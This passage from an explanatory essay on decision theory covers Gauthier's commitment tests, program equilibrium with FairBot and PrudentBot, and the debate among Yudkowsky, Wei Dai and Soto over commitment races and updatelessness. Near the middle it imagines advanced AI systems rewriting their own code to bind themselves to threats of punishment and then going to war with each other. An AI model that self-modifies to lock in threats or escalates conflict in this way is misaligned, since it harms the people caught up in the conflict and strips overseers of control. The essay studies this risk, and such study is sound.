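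The revised test matches many people's judgements about some of the earlier cases. The hitchhiker who pays is far better off than if she had been unwilling to pay, and the man who sees the bomb would be far worse off if he kept to a policy of taking the left box. But the test also requires the man who woke from the deep sleep to cut off his leg, since the fact that he was going to do so gave him thirty good years. Having benefited from a commitment doesn't always seem to be enough reason to keep it.

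MacIntosh thinks both of Gauthier's theories fail on their own terms. He argues that the same acts turn out to be rational under them as under the ordinary theory, so they support neither assurances nor threats. He thinks the correct theory would support both. He proposes that a rational agent should sometimes change what she wants, so that she then most prefers to retaliate or return the help. Such an agent resembles Schwarz's proud man, who would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer.

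Gauthier ends by conceding that what an agent can expect from a course of action changes as she learns more, and that no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on those reasons will look best from every point in her life.

### Programs that read each other

Gauthier's agents have to judge character from outside, and each must still decide what to do once the other has cooperated. Computer programs can avoid both difficulties. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The outputs determine the payoffs, and the players have nothing more to decide. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

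The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two players who both submit it get 3 each. If one of them submits a different program, the texts no longer match, so the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is stable even though they play only once.

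A pretender has no advantage here, because the other program reads the same text that determines what her program does. In Gauthier's terms, p is 1 and q is 0.

However, this program defects against anything that isn't an exact copy of itself, so an extra space is enough to prevent cooperation between two players who had the same idea. In 2014, a group that included Patrick LaVictoire and Yudkowsky studied programs that look for proofs instead. One of them, called FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise.

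When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's, and it isn't obvious that either search will ever succeed. A result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that both do. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. The argument then goes as follows:

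1. Suppose there is a proof of S. It contains a proof that each program cooperates.
2. Each FairBot would then find a proof that the other cooperates, so each would cooperate, and S would be true.
3. The formal system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if S is provable, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S. Both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

The argument also applies to programs with different text, even those written by strangers in different languages, so long as each program can search for proofs about the other. If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The original result assumes unlimited searches, but Andrew Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches that stop at a fixed proof length.

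FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. The group therefore described a second program, PrudentBot, which before cooperating also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, but defects against unconditional cooperators. This is closer to what a selfish player would want than FairBot's behavior is, but further from most people's idea of fairness.

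All of this is consistent with ordinary game theory, in which a player should defect when her choice has no influence on the other's. Submitting a program does influence what the other program does, because that program reads hers and responds to it. A follower of CDT who expects the other player to submit the program that compares texts will submit it too, since this causes the other program to cooperate and gets her 3 instead of 1. She has bound herself, much like the hitchhiker who sends her bank an irrevocable order. If she could override her program after the other had cooperated, she would, and the problem would be Gauthier's again.

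So program equilibrium doesn't show that cooperating in the original game is rational, and it doesn't require cooperation in the game of programs either. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other can do no better than to submit one too, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

### Committing first

There are also unequal equilibria. Suppose one player submits a program that cooperates half the time with a program that always cooperates, and defects against every other program. The other player does best to submit unconditional cooperation, which earns her an average of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, because any other program earns her at most 1. The first player then averages 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.

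He should submit this program if he can show it to her before she writes hers. It is a threat in Gauthier's sense, because if it fails he gets 1 instead of the 3 he could have had. Under the revised test, a rational agent couldn't make such a threat sincerely. But a program will carry out the threat whether or not doing so still serves its author, so binding makes bad threats credible as well as good promises.

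Each player would therefore like to commit first. Suppose each can either commit to the demanding program at once or wait to see the other's program and respond. If both wait, they agree to cooperate.

| | Other player waits | Other player demands |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 1.5 |
| Demand | 4 | 1 |

If a player thinks the other will wait with probability s, demanding is worth 1 + 3s and waiting is worth 1.5 + 1.5s, so demanding is better when s is more than one third. Two players who each put s at one half will both demand, since each expects 2.5 from demanding and 2.25 from waiting. Both will then get 1, the same as two ordinary defectors, even though each chose the best policy by her own probabilities.

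The game has the structure of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, unless the other driver has just done the same. According to the argument about "commitment races", agents who choose only by consequences will often be in this position. They give in to credible threats, because resisting would leave them worse off, and they threaten anyone they expect to give in. So each gains by committing before the others, and the hurry leads them to commit when they know least. An agent can commit first in this sense without committing earlier in time, as long as the other takes its commitment into account when deciding. An agent who can predict another may therefore have to respond to a commitment that the other hasn't made yet.

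The main worry behind this argument is advanced AI systems, which might bind themselves by rewriting their own code. In one imagined case, two systems each resolve early on to punish bullies severely. Each counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds what a formula for fair bargaining would give, but their formulas differ slightly. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they go to war. In human life, reputation and moderate stakes usually keep such conflicts small, but the argument's proponents doubt that this would hold for agents who can commit themselves completely.

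Yudkowsky replied that commitment races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to someone who has already committed. Suppose two people will share $10 if they can agree on a division and get nothing if they can't. One insists on $6, and the other thinks $5 each is fair. In the second person's place, Yudkowsky would accept the demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first person would then average slightly less than $5, so she would gain nothing by committing early. In the game of programs, a player could likewise give in to the demanding program slightly less than two thirds of the time. Its author would then average just under 3, less than he would get by cooperating.

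Someone who faces an irrevocable demand for $6 gets $4 by accepting it but averages about $3.33 by following Yudkowsky's policy. Refusing is another known loss for the sake of a policy, and it helps only if people who might make such demands can predict it. The policy's result also depends on what each person considers fair. If one sincerely thinks she deserves $6 and the other thinks she deserves $5, they will lose the whole $10 about one time in six, which is wasteful but much better than open conflict.

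Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, is less confident that the problem has a good solution. He doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's example into a general rule, and Yudkowsky agrees that he has no derivation from first principles. A defender of the original argument accepts that sensible agents would probably behave in roughly this way, but points out that they would no longer be choosing purely by consequences. He also thinks that if many agents have defences against exploitation, early demands will mostly lead to damaging fights. The incentive to race would then be weaker, though a designer thinking in terms of CDT or ordinary game theory could still build an agent that races.

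### Whether updatelessness helps

Martín Soto argues that being updateless doesn't solve the problem of the race, even though an updateless agent has no need to bind herself. In the table above, an updateless agent whose prior gives the other player an even chance of waiting will make the demand. If the other player is also updateless and has a similar prior, they will both get 1.

Soto thinks the difficulty comes from a trade-off that no decision theory removes. An agent who lets her choice depend on what the other player does can avoid the worst outcome, but the other player can exploit her by committing first. Ignoring what the other player does protects her from this, but then she can't respond if her prior turns out to be wrong. Working out what the other player will probably do has the same effect as observing it, because what she learns may make her give in. She may therefore have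 reason to commit before she has thought very much.

His example is a version of the counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. The predictor asks for money if the trillionth digit is odd, and pays out if it is even and the agent would have paid had it been odd. An agent who doesn't know the digit would like to be someone who pays. Once she calculates that it is odd, she has the usual reason to refuse. If she expects the offer, she may therefore prefer not to calculate the digit, although knowing it could be useful for something else.

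Gathering all the information and then deciding which of it to use doesn't help. If that decision depends on the information, the other player can exploit it as before, and otherwise the agent is just following her prior. According to Soto, FDT has the same difficulty because it relies on beliefs about how the agent's procedure affects others, and an agent with those beliefs may have reason to commit at once. He describes a range of positions between updating on everything and updating on nothing, and finds no general rule for choosing one.

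Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to remain ignorant. Whatever she learns, she can respond as her earlier self would have wanted, so information can't harm her unless someone punishes her for having it. Soto agrees, and says that his talk of agents who are afraid to learn was a simplification. But an updateless agent's prior must already determine which information may change her behaviour, and this will differ between agents with different priors, so two of them may still end up with incompatible policies.

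Another reader proposed that an agent should update on her own calculations but not on her observations. Thinking would then never put her at a disadvantage, so she would have no reason to commit hastily. She would refuse to pay in the mugging based on pi, but the reader considers this loss acceptable because such cases are probably rare. Soto doubts that calculating and observing can be sharply separated. He also points out that the proposal works best if everyone adopts it, and that an agent who expects others to update on their calculations may see an advantage in committing before they do.

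Yudkowsky finds it hard to believe that two highly intelligent agents who understood each other would have no way to avoid a result that is bad for both. Soto replies that greater intelligence helps most with tasks whose difficulty stays fixed. He compares avoiding a commitment race to playing Go against a copy of oneself, because the opponent gets better at finding an advantage as one improves. He thinks it less likely than not that very advanced AI systems will all settle on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily.
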